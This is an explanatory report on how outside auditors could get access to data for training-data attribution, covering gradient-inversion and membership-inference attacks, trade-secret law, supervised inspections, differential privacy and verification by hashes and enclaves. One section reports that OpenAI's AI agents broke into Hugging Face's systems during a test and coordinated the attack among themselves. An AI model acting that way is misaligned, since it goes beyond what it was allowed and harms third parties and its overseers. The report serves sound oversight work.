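An auditor rarely needs to know whom a training example is about, but removing names before sharing the files changes the tokens, and therefore the gradients and fingerprints. The auditor would then be scoring text the model never trained on. It is better to compute the scores from the original text on the company's machines and hide the names only when a person reads the top-ranked examples.

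Batch 17 is an easy case for privacy, because a contractor wrote its 5,000 conversations and they should contain few details of real people. The company might offer to show auditors the contractors' batches but withhold its users' conversations. But users' conversations could be the source of the bad advice, like the withheld wellness forum in the earlier example, so they need attribution scores even if nobody outside the company reads them.

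### How gradients reveal text

The company might offer per-example gradients instead of documents, but a gradient can reveal the text that produced it. For a text of one token, a layer's gradient is eaᵀ, where a is the layer's input and e is the error signal at its output. If a = (2, 1) and e = (3, −1), the gradient is the matrix with rows (6, 3) and (−2, −1). Both rows are multiples of (2, 1), so anyone who sees the gradient can recover the input up to a scale factor.

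In the first layer, that input represents a particular token, and an attacker who has the model's list of token vectors can look up which one. A longer text produces a sum of such tables, but the attacker can still test whether each token's vector fits, provided the text has fewer tokens than the layer has inputs. The gradient for the list of token vectors can reveal even more. In models that use this list only for reading input, an entry gets a gradient only if its token appears in the text, so the gradient shows which words the text contains.

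In 2019, Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han reconstructed images and sentences from gradients. They started with random input and adjusted it until its gradient matched the original gradient. Averaging gradients over many examples makes this much harder, but attribution needs a separate gradient for each example, which makes private data easiest to reconstruct.

Projection reduces the risk, because a few thousand random sums are harder to turn back into text than the billions of numbers they came from. But an attacker can still use them to confirm a guess. Anyone with the model's weights and the projection's seed can compute the shortened gradient of a suspected document and look for it in the store. A match across thousands of numbers is very unlikely to be chance, so this test is far more reliable than measuring how well the model predicts the document.

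The fingerprints that label the gradients in a store like dattri-LLM's can also leak information. Unless computing them requires a secret key, anyone with access to the store can check whether the company trained on a text they already have, even without the model's weights. The company should therefore keep the store itself and compute the fingerprints with a key that it shares only with the auditor.

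### How scores reveal membership

Attribution scores are much smaller than gradients, but a ranked list of training documents still shows some of what the company trained on. Even a single score can reveal something about other people's data. Suppose two data owners have identical records, and either record is enough to get a prediction right. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, gives each owner 0.5. If one owner leaves, the other's value rises to 1, and the remaining owner can infer from that change that somebody else's record is gone.

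In *Threshold KNN-Shapley*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of leak on a method that calculates Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case according to the K most similar examples. In their test, a trusted server tells each data owner the Shapley value of their own record, as a marketplace for medical data might. The attacker uses changes in these values to judge whether another person's record is in the dataset. Several owners could pool their values to do this.

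The attack worked, but usually not well. Wang and colleagues tested it on nine datasets with eight settings of K, and measured how often it ranked a record that was present above one that was absent. The rate ranged from 50.2%, about the same as guessing, to 76.5%, and was below 60% in 47 of the 72 combinations. They say they did not try to build the best possible attack, so a determined attacker might do better.

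If an attribution method divides credit among examples, a contractor that regularly received scores for its own batch might notice when the company bought similar conversations from a competitor. This leak would be much weaker with methods that only compare gradients, provided the model stays the same.

The harmful answers being explained can leak too. *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, March 2026) studies organisations that use private data only to choose public training examples. A hospital, for instance, could score millions of public texts by how much each would help with its patients' records, then train only on the best ones. One way to score each text is to average its TRAK scores across the private records. The attacker in this study sees those averages, knows the public texts and the algorithm, and has a list of records that the hospital may have used.

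In an audit, the harmful answers would play the same role as the patients' records. Suppose an attacker has three users' conversations, A, B and C, and knows that the company averaged its scores over two of them. The attacker calculates how strongly each conversation would be linked to two public documents. The example's numbers are invented.

| Conversation | Score for document 1 | Score for document 2 |
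|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 8 |

If the company publishes averages of 4 for document 1 and 5 for document 2, it must have used A and C, because A and B would have given 3 and 3, and B and C would have given 1 and 6. With more conversations and documents, the attacker looks for the conversation weights that best reproduce the published scores. A weight near zero means the company probably didn't use that conversation.

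Wahdany and colleagues also adapted a more general attack. The attacker repeats the scoring on many random subsets of the candidate records, with each record in exactly half of them. For each record, the attacker finds the public example whose score depends most on whether the record is present, then judges whether the published score fits better with the record present or absent. Across six datasets and two selection methods, TRAK leaked less than a method based on the most similar image, because averaging dilutes each record's effect. But TRAK remained highly vulnerable when the private set was small. Withholding the scores did not prevent leakage, because the list of selected examples also leaked information. The final model did too, after the researchers had inserted a few specially made examples into the public pool.

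An audit could easily cover only a few answers. If the company explains a dozen harmful ones, each accounts for a twelfth of the average. The attacker must already have the text of a conversation, which limits the danger, but confirming that the conversation was among the dozen would reveal that its user had received dangerous medical advice.

The risk that attribution scores reveal training data is mostly a reason to be careful about publishing them. Auditors who have the training record already know what it contains, so the scores reveal little more to them. The public version could give totals for whole batches, with random noise added if necessary. Auditors could also run attribution on the model's answers to prompts written for the audit instead of its answers to real users.

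### What counts as a trade secret

American and EU law use much the same test for a trade secret. The information must not be generally known or easy for people in the field to find out, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to protect it.

A company's data sources, mixing proportions and filtering rules may all qualify as trade secrets. Most pages in a web corpus are public, but the selection of pages can still be secret. A good mixture is also expensive to find because the company has to train many models to compare the alternatives, and a competitor that learned the result could skip that work. The fact that a company used web pages or Wikipedia is a much weaker candidate, since anyone could guess it. The company should therefore have to say which parts of the training record are secret, instead of claiming protection for all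 of it.

A company can show a trade secret to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement without necessarily losing legal protection for it. The law requires reasonable precautions, and companies routinely share secrets with employees, suppliers and lawyers. In one precedent involving training data, OpenAI agreed in September 2024 to let lawyers for authors who were suing it inspect its data in a secured room, on a computer with no internet connection.

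The company can fairly reply that a contract only helps after a breach. If a filtering recipe becomes public, no court can make it secret again, and a small non-profit auditor could not pay for the loss. An auditor who later joins a competitor also can't forget what they have read. These are good reasons to keep the files on the company's premises, limit who sees them and restrict which other developers the auditor may work for, but weaker reasons to refuse access altogether, since the company accepts similar risks when its own engineers change jobs.

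Anthropic made a similar distinction in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). It said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Its solution was to give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It had begun by giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

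### What the law already makes public

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025, and the duty took effect on 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The template covers fine-tuning as well as pretraining. It is meant to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights, while allowing providers to protect trade secrets.

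California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets, which is far less information than attribution needs.

| What attribution needs | EU summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| The documents | Names of large public datasets; the web domains that supplied the most text | Sources or owners of the datasets |
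| Exact quantities and repeats | Size in broad ranges | Number of data points, which may be a range |
| Mixture and filtering | General account of steps such as removing illegal content | Whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why |
| Each fine-tuning batch | General description of private data from third parties | Whether the developer bought or licensed data |
| Training order | Nothing | Nothing |

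The EU's middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two companies could tick the same box even if one had 10,000 times as much text as the other. Large providers list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content, so a small wellness forum could be left off the list and still have caused the bad advice. California's summary might name the contractor behind batch 17, but it wouldn't include any conversations.

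xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk and now part of SpaceX, sued California in December 2025, arguing that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation and forces it to speak. Its trade-secret argument builds on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide data. The Supreme Court held in that case that trade secrets can be property and that a government may owe compensation if it discloses them after promising not to. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued.

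The case concerns public disclosure, including to competitors. A law that required companies to open their records only to auditors bound by confidentiality would take much less from them, so it should be easier to defend against the same argument. Auditor access would also be far more useful for attribution than a longer public summary.

### Copies that attackers could steal

Anyone who copies a model's final weights has the model, and attribution often requires more than those weights. TracIn uses several checkpoints, and a late checkpoint may be nearly as valuable as the finished model. A thief who also had the optimizer state could continue training from where the company stopped.

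*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates the security risks of different kinds of access. It was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google, and draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including staff from AI companies and outside evaluators. A risk is "high" if the access is a main route to the harm and the harm would be much harder to cause without it. The ratings below are for the two kinds of access that matter most to attribution.

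| Risk | Reading the model's internals | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | High | Not rated |
| Learning enough to build a similar model | Medium | High |
| Tampering with the model | Not rated | Medium |
| Getting round its safeguards | Medium | Low |
| Using its abilities to cause harm | Medium | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | High | High |
| Stolen passwords or keys | Medium | Medium |

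An auditor who holds both the weights and the training data has the finished product and much of what Hurel and colleagues call the blueprint, meaning the data and the methods used to prepare them. Knowing the training data could also help an attacker poison a later version of the model.

Hurel and colleagues gave the highest overall rating to permission to change the model's internals. Attribution methods only need to read those internals, although retraining checks require someone to train a separate copy. The ratings have no separate entries for gradients, checkpoints or optimizer states. Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical, so the ratings are informed opinions rather than measured rates of theft.

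The harm that companies fear has happened at least once. In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, and the weights then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Outside evaluators are also targets. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and ran up substantial charges. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and increased its spending on security.

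Both examples support keeping weights and data off auditors' own systems. Meta distributed copies, which an attribution audit should avoid. An audit on the company's machines adds people and passwords but no new copies outside the company. Hurel and colleagues recommend session logs, staff screening, passwords that expire automatically and environments from which users can't export files. They also suggest secure enclaves for access to weights. The developer would handle most of the technical controls and share most of the contractual ones with the auditor.

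Companies already take comparable risks with their suppliers. Hurel and colleagues mention a contractor that left open a folder of guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models, although nobody found evidence of malicious use. They conclude that protections on evaluators' access should match the particular threat rather than restrict all access. They add that companies signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access", including to internal components where appropriate. The code doesn't define "sufficient", so a company could sign it and still not let evaluators compute gradients.

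### If attribution points to copyrighted works

An audit of bad medical advice could produce evidence for an unrelated lawsuit. Suppose the top-ranked training example is a passage from a pirated pharmacology textbook. The publisher would learn that the company had trained on its book, and could argue that the book had shaped a commercial product. A court might order the auditor to hand over its files despite the confidentiality agreement. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works.

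The attribution score would probably add less to such a case than the training record. A publisher has to show that the company copied its book, and the book's presence in the corpus is evidence of copying even if its score is zero. In the Anthropic case, the judge ruled before the settlement that training on the books was fair use but building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. That distinction did not depend on how much any one book had influenced the model.

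A high attribution score doesn't show that the model reproduces a work, because a top-ranked passage can look unrelated to the output. Scores could matter more in a dispute over money, because a claimant who asks for a share of profits has to connect those profits to the infringement. A publisher would cite a high score as evidence of that connection, though a developer could equally cite a low score as evidence against it.

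The company can reasonably ask the auditor to limit the audit to the question about medical advice and to identify sources by code instead of by name in anything it publishes. But refusing the audit would not remove the liability, which comes from the copying. Copyright owners who sue may obtain the training record anyway, as the authors suing OpenAI did.

### Control over what auditors publish

Access under confidentiality answers much of the trade-secret objection, but the company may also want to control what the auditor makes public. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), published on 13 October, cited two unnamed people familiar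 with the talks who said that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over publication.

These people said the companies feared that published findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators working inside one company could take information to another. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Another person told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what a company regards as crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions.

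Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

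METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

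A committee of the British Parliament then asked for the full version. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), saying that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day, arguing that a case for keeping material from the public does not rule out showing it to a committee in confidence, and asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December (Byrne, 2026).

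Byrne's argument follows trade-secret law, which permits disclosure under confidentiality. But a confidential copy would still leave the public relying on someone else's judgement. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who writes about AI risk, objected to this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* on 25 September, before the evaluators' new arrangements began. She wants the evidence itself to be public. She considers it premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety, because there are no settled ways to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. She also thinks nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement.

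Her objection also applies to attribution. Methods differ so much in accuracy that being told batch 17 caused the bad advice means little to readers who don't know which method the auditor used. Redactions could also do more damage here than in most audits, because the most influential training examples are both the audit's finding and the company's confidential data.

The auditor could publish some of the evidence without exposing the data. It could name the method, explain how it chose the harmful answers, and say whether it scored the whole fine-tuning set. It could also publish the ranking with a code for each batch, so readers could see that one batch scored twice as high as another without seeing the contents of either. The contract should guarantee the auditor's right to publish all of this, and to say how much was redacted and whether the conclusion depends on the redacted material.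 The company in the example has a particularly weak case for refusing, because it has already used an attribution result to blame a supplier in public.

### What each asset exposes

The last column gives the minimum access an auditor would need to use each asset for attribution, assuming the auditor can also check that the files are genuine.

| Asset | What it exposes | Weakest form that would still serve attribution |
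|---|---|---|
| Training documents | Personal data, licensed text and the choice of sources | Calculations on the exact tokenised files, on the company's machines; names hidden when people read the results |
| Mixture and filtering rules | A recipe that competitors could copy | A record of what the model actually trained on, with order and repeats |
| Harmful answers | Users' conversations | Similar answers to prompts written for the audit |
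| Final weights | The whole model | Gradients that the company computes for texts the auditor chooses |
| Checkpoints | Earlier copies of the model, some nearly finished | The same calculation at a few checkpoints that the auditor selects |
| Optimizer states | What a thief would need to continue training | A random selection of entries, with the matching gradient entries |
| Per-example gradients | Much of the text that produced them | Shortened gradients that stay with the company, which returns only the comparisons |
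| Attribution scores | Which documents the company trained on, and possibly which answers it studied | Scores for coded batches; scores for single examples only where the auditor needs to check them |

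## Queries that the developer runs for the auditor

In a developer-run query, the company runs the auditor's program on its own machines and returns only the result, so the auditor can get attribution scores without holding the conversations or the weights. The auditor chooses the calculation, but the company controls what it releases.

### The procedure, step by step

A free software library called PySyft supports this kind of work. In OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data*, the non-profit that develops the library sets out a procedure that an audit of batch 17 could follow:

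1. The company gives the auditor mock data, which are invented files with the same structure as the real ones. Here they might be a few hundred made-up conversations, split into tokens and labelled by batch, plus a small model with the assistant's architecture and random weights.
2. The auditor writes the analysis as if the real files were available.
3. The auditor runs the code on the mock files to check that it finishes and returns results in the right form.
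4. The company reads the code and approves it, asks for changes or refuses.
5. The company runs the approved code on the real conversations and weights.
6. Staff check the output for confidential material.
7. The company releases the result, in full or as a summary.

Scores from a model with random weights are meaningless, so the auditor can use the mock files only to check that the program works. To find out whether the method gives sensible answers, the auditor would have to try it first on a model with public training data, such as OLMo 2.

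The company reads the code because a program could be written to smuggle data out in its results. A 64-bit number can hold eight ordinary characters, so 5,000 "scores" could carry 40,000 characters of text. Rounding each score to three digits reduces this to about one character per score, or about 5,000 in total, so the company still needs to read the code.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes an early use of PySyft at the French video platform Dailymotion in 2023. Outside researchers wanted to know whether the platform's recommendation algorithm disproportionately favoured suggestive videos. They submitted code and an explanation, Dailymotion ran the code on its own records, and the results showed that it did not. Because the researchers never saw the data, the company could skip an extensive legal review. Avoiding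 such reviews would be an advantage in an audit that needs dozens of queries.

In every use Beers and Toner knew of, the system's owner could refuse any question. They suggest legislation to make companies comply with important research that they would rather decline. Without such a law, the audit contract would have to require compliance, for instance by listing the permitted grounds for refusal. Otherwise, the company in the example could approve a query about batch 17 and reject the same query about batch 9.

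### The EleutherAI and OpenMined demonstration

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, worked with OpenMined to try the procedure on a language model's training data. EleutherAI played the developer, hosting a private collection of over 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web text, but the UK AI Safety Institute had supplied a non-public set with many mentions of three relatively harmless biological agents, which stood in for more dangerous pathogens. The agents were the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and RSV, a common respiratory virus. An outside evaluator had to find out whether the collection contained information about the three agents without reading it.

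The evaluator's code used TF-IDF, a search formula that ranks a document highly if it often uses a term that few other documents use. The search flagged about 60 documents. EleutherAI's staff inspected them and gave the evaluator a summary, but not the documents.

The organisers already knew which documents were about the three agents, so they could measure the search's accuracy. Precision is the share of flagged documents that were correct, and recall is the share of correct documents that the search flagged.

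| Search term | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| "RSV" | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| "influenza" | 0.21 | 0.57 |

The search did best on "subtilis", probably because people write that name in fewer ways. For "RSV", about nine in ten of the flagged documents were false matches, and the search missed four in ten of the relevant ones. EleutherAI explains that it only wanted to know whether the collection covered each agent, which doesn't require finding every document.

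The demonstration searched text but did not compute attribution. It used neither gradients nor weights, so it could not have shown whether any document had affected a model. EleutherAI and OpenMined mention gradients and weights as assets that future projects could examine.

In a real audit, nobody would have had a list of correct documents, so the evaluator could not have known that most of the "RSV" results were wrong. The two organisations concluded that evaluators must measure how well a method works before they run it on data they can't see, and this applies to attribution too. Someone had to read the missed documents to notice that many were about products and reagents. For such cases, the organisations suggest that the developer release a small sample. An attribution audit would need something similar, such as a supervised reading of the top-ranked conversations.

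### What an attribution request would contain

An attribution request has to be more detailed than a search request, which can be a few words long. The auditor has to specify at least six things, because the company could change the answer by choosing any of them itself.

| Item | Request in the case of batch 17 | Risk if the company chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour to explain | 50 harmful answers, which the auditor draws at random from replies to prompts written for the audit | It picks the answers that make batch 17 look worst |
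| Model version | The assistant that gave the bad advice, with a hash of its weights | It uses the retrained assistant |
| Method | Influence functions with EK-FAC: the exact code, the settings and the data for estimating curvature | It tries several methods and reports the most convenient one |
| Candidate set | Every fine-tuning conversation as tokenised, with repeats and the size of each batch | It leaves a batch off the list |
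| Checkpoints | The final weights for EK-FAC; for a second run with TracIn, five evenly spaced checkpoints and their learning rates | It picks the checkpoints at which batch 17 scores highest |
| Output format | Each coded batch's total score, average score and number of conversations, plus the error log | It reports only which batch came first |

The output should include both totals and averages because a total favours large batches. If two batches have the same average score, one with 5,000 conversations will have ten times the total of one with 500.

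As a control, the auditor should also ask the company to run the same calculation on 50 harmless answers about unrelated subjects. If batch 17 ranks first for cake recipes as well as for bad medical advice, its conversations probably just have unusually large gradients. The auditor should require the company to report every run of the code, including failed ones, so that it can't repeat the analysis until it gets a result it likes.

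One drawback is that the company learns what the auditor suspects before anyone has a result. The auditor could hide the real question among several others. According to Beers and Toner, OpenMined was also working on ways to keep researchers' code private from the company. A company that can't read the code needs another way to stop it from taking out confidential information.

### Output limits and differential privacy

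Publishing only totals for large groups does not by itself hide the individual scores. Suppose the developer reports that batch 17 has a total score of 0.300. The auditor then asks for the total without one conversation and gets 0.292, so that conversation's score must be 0.008. A rule against reporting on small groups wouldn't prevent this, since both groups contain about 5,000 conversations.

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, deals with this by adding random noise to each result. It guarantees that any result is nearly as likely without a given document as with it:

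P(result with the document) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 1, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the document was in the total could be at most 73% sure after seeing the result.

To release a total this way, the company first clips the scores, so that any above c counts as c and any below −c counts as −c. Adding or removing one document can then change the total by at most c. The company sums the clipped scores and adds noise from a Laplace distribution (a symmetrical, sharply peaked curve) with a scale of c/ε.

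With c = 0.01 and ε = 1, the noise has a scale of 0.01 ÷ 1 = 0.01, which is also its average size. It stays within 0.03 of zero 95% of the time. If a data source has a true total of 0.30, the company will therefore usually report a total between 0.27 and 0.33, so the finding still holds. But the noise obscures a single document's score, which is at most 0.01 after clipping, because the noise is larger than that 37% of the time.

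The company can report every batch's total at the same ε, as long as each conversation belongs to only one batch. The auditor should ignore small differences between batches, because noise alone produces gaps of up to about 0.04 in 95% of comparisons.

Clipping can distort the ranking. If three conversations in batch 9 score 0.10 each, they total 0.30 before clipping but only 0.03 after it. Batch 9 would then look much less important than a batch in which thirty conversations score 0.01 each, although both have the same true total. Raising the limit c from 0.01 to 0.10 would correct this but make the noise ten times larger. The auditor should choose c in advance, based on trials with an open model, because a limit chosen after looking at the real scores could reveal something about them.

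Repeated questions weaken the protection. If the company added fresh noise each time, an auditor who asked the same question 100 times could average the answers and cut the typical error to about 0.001, small enough to detect a single document. In the worst case, the ε values of separate queries about the same documents add up, so ten queries at ε = 1 give only the protection of ε = 10. The company therefore has to set a total ε budget, and the auditor has to decide which questions to use it on. By the same arithmetic, a user with ten conversations in the training set gets far weaker protection than a user with one.

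A larger caveat is that the calculation holds the model and all the other scores fixed, so it protects a document's presence in the total but not in the training data. Training without that document would have produced a slightly different model and changed every other document's score. If 5,000 other scores each rose by 0.00001, the total would rise by 0.05, five times the change that the noise is designed to hide. Even with the model fixed, removing one example can alter the others' scores in TRAK and influence functions, because both use the training data to correct for curvature.

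The company therefore can't promise its users that adding noise to the totals hides whether it trained on their conversations. To promise that, it would have to train the model with differential privacy, which usually makes a model less accurate. The noise also doesn't protect the harmful answers under study, which is another reason to use prompts written for the audit.

### Working at the developer's premises

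Attribution often takes several rounds of looking at results and adjusting the code, which is slow if the company reviews every round. The company could instead let the auditor work with the real files on its premises under supervision. Parties to copyright lawsuits have already tried this arrangement with training data.

The New York Times and other newspapers sued OpenAI for copying their articles, and on 4 October 2024 a federal judge approved rules for inspecting the training data. The *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (U.S. District Court, Southern District of New York, 2024) allowed the newspapers' lawyers and experts to work in a secure room, on a laptop connected to a computer that held the data. They could not bring phones or drives. They could use their own software if they supplied it seven days ahead and OpenAI approved it, and OpenAI could not unreasonably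 withhold approval. The company could watch from outside the room, but only to prevent copying.

The visitors could not copy training data into their notes, but they could record file names, numbers of hits and "match scores". To take an excerpt away, they had to save it in a special folder, and OpenAI then had seven business days to release it or object. A judge would settle any remaining dispute.

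These rules would suit attribution quite well, since an attribution score is much the same kind of number as a match score. The main gap is that they cover only data, while an auditor would also need the weights and enough computing power to calculate gradients. The same court's *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) applied nearly identical rules to post-training data held by Microsoft, which is the same kind of data as batch 17.

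In a joint letter to the judge on 1 November 2024, the newspapers complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week of the inspection. They said OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and had shut down searches in progress. They had spent 27 person-days in the room and found millions of their works, but didn't know how many more there were.

OpenAI replied in the same letter that it had set up hundreds of terabytes of data for inspection. It said the newspapers' experts had caused the disruptions by overwhelming the system with malformed searches, and that the experts had asked for hundreds of irrelevant programs, including some that didn't exist. OpenAI had also offered to run some of their better-defined searches itself, which would have turned part of the inspection into developer-run queries.

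On 14 November, OpenAI engineers accidentally erased the newspapers' search data from one of two virtual machines. By then, the newspapers' side had spent more than 150 hours searching that month (Austin, 2024). The two sides then spent three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run, according to the News Plaintiffs' July motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

More seriously, the newspapers allege in the motion that OpenAI had already searched its training data for their work when it told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools for searching the data efficiently. They say this emerged only in April 2026, when the court made an OpenAI witness testify a second time. OpenAI disputes this account. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that the company defended the hundreds of hours and millions of dollars it had spent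 on disclosure.

Whoever is right, the newspapers depended on OpenAI to tell them what its systems could do, and they needed a court order to question its witness again. An auditor under a voluntary contract cannot compel testimony. Courts can also order a company to hand over the data itself. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes a case brought by authors in which OpenAI had to produce a complete dataset under a security protocol, despite its objection that this would expose the data on a less secure system.

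### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test. Three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI's offices: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms on which they worked.

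They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate and spent six days on site over three visits. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose during training, which is the question attribution would try to answer.

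The outside researchers interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask OpenAI for datasets but couldn't retrieve data directly from its systems. They also couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report, but they could describe the terms and state whether the redactions mattered. They said that, apart from what they noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

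OpenAI planned only a two-day visit. It gave the researchers about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 records from a simpler and broader search, including some they already had.

They then checked whether the new set was complete. The agents had coordinated the attack on an improvised message board, and the researchers had a separate copy of its contents. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the record of the agent that wrote each one. From this, they concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

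An auditor could test a list of fine-tuning data in the same way. The company's delivery logs and contractor payments are separate evidence of what data it acquired, so the auditor could pick 100 deliveries at random and look for each in the candidate set. The company would have to explain any that were missing.

Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged a pressure that any invited auditor faces. They knew their report might discourage companies from letting outsiders investigate future incidents, and this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

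Critics objected to the terms of the investigation. Fortune (2026) reported that it had excluded a separate break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, thought OpenAI's conditions made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, said that six days of supervised access for hand-picked investigators was not the same as making the information public. Wildeford's criticism is strongest on scope, because the investigation covered only seven questions, and careful work on those could not answer others. It is weaker on the questions the researchers did examine, since they found the gaps in their data and got OpenAI to fill most of them.

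### Did the company run the stated code?

Whether the auditor works remotely or on site, the company controls the machine and could run the code on a list that omits the wellness forum, load a different version of the assistant, or change the scores before releasing them. OpenMined noted that evaluators need to know that an evaluation ran as specified and on the promised data, but left this problem to future work. Beers and Toner also note that owners could delete a model's logs or substitute another model for the one under audit.

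Hashes can prevent some of this if the company commits to its files in advance. The company joins each conversation to a secret random value, which stops outsiders from testing guesses about its contents, and hashes the result. It then combines these hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. The company gives the auditor this final hash before it knows which behaviour the auditor will ask about, ideally as soon as training ends. It also provides a hash of the weights.

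The company can later prove that a conversation was on the list by revealing the conversation, its random value and a few other hashes (no more than 13 for a list of 5,000 conversations). The auditor recomputes the final hash from these and checks that it matches the one received earlier, without seeing the rest of the list.

This stops the company from editing the list once it knows the question, but it doesn't show that the original list was complete or that the query used those files. The auditor's program could hash the files it reads and print the hashes with the scores, but a company willing to cheat could print the expected hashes anyway.

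The auditor can test the run with planted conversations. Before training, the auditor gives the company 20 conversations that mention an invented fact, and the company scatters them through the batches. After training, the auditor asks which conversations made the model state that fact. If the planted ones do not rank near the top, something is wrong with the data, the model or the method. If the company leaves out a random 10% of its conversations, there is an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one planted conversation is missing.

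But a company with something to hide will choose which conversations to leave out. It will leave out the wellness forum, where it would never have let the auditor plant any. It could also recognise the planted conversations and keep them.

The auditor can no longer plant anything in the training data of the assistant in the example, but could use copies of that data that other people hold. The contractor who wrote batch 17 may still have the original files and has good reason to cooperate. The auditor could pick a few dozen conversations from those files and ask the company to prove that each is on its committed list, word for word. The same check would work for other suppliers' batches, but not for conversations with users or pages the company scraped itself.

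A company could pass all these checks and still run different code on the query that matters. Preventing that requires evidence from the computation itself, such as remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of which code it has loaded.

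## Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs

A secure enclave is a part of a computer designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter it. If the company's conversations, the assistant's weights and the auditor's program are all loaded into one, remote attestation can stop the company from secretly swapping the program or editing the scores. Cryptographic methods can do much the same without special hardware, but so far only for small models.

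### How an enclave works

On an ordinary server, the operating system and the people who run the server can read everything in memory. A processor with enclaves stops both from reading one protected area. In recent designs, this area holds a whole virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), so it can run normal programs.

The processor also encrypts the protected memory. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the processor makes a new key each time an enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. Anyone who inspects the memory chips should find only scrambled data. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk.

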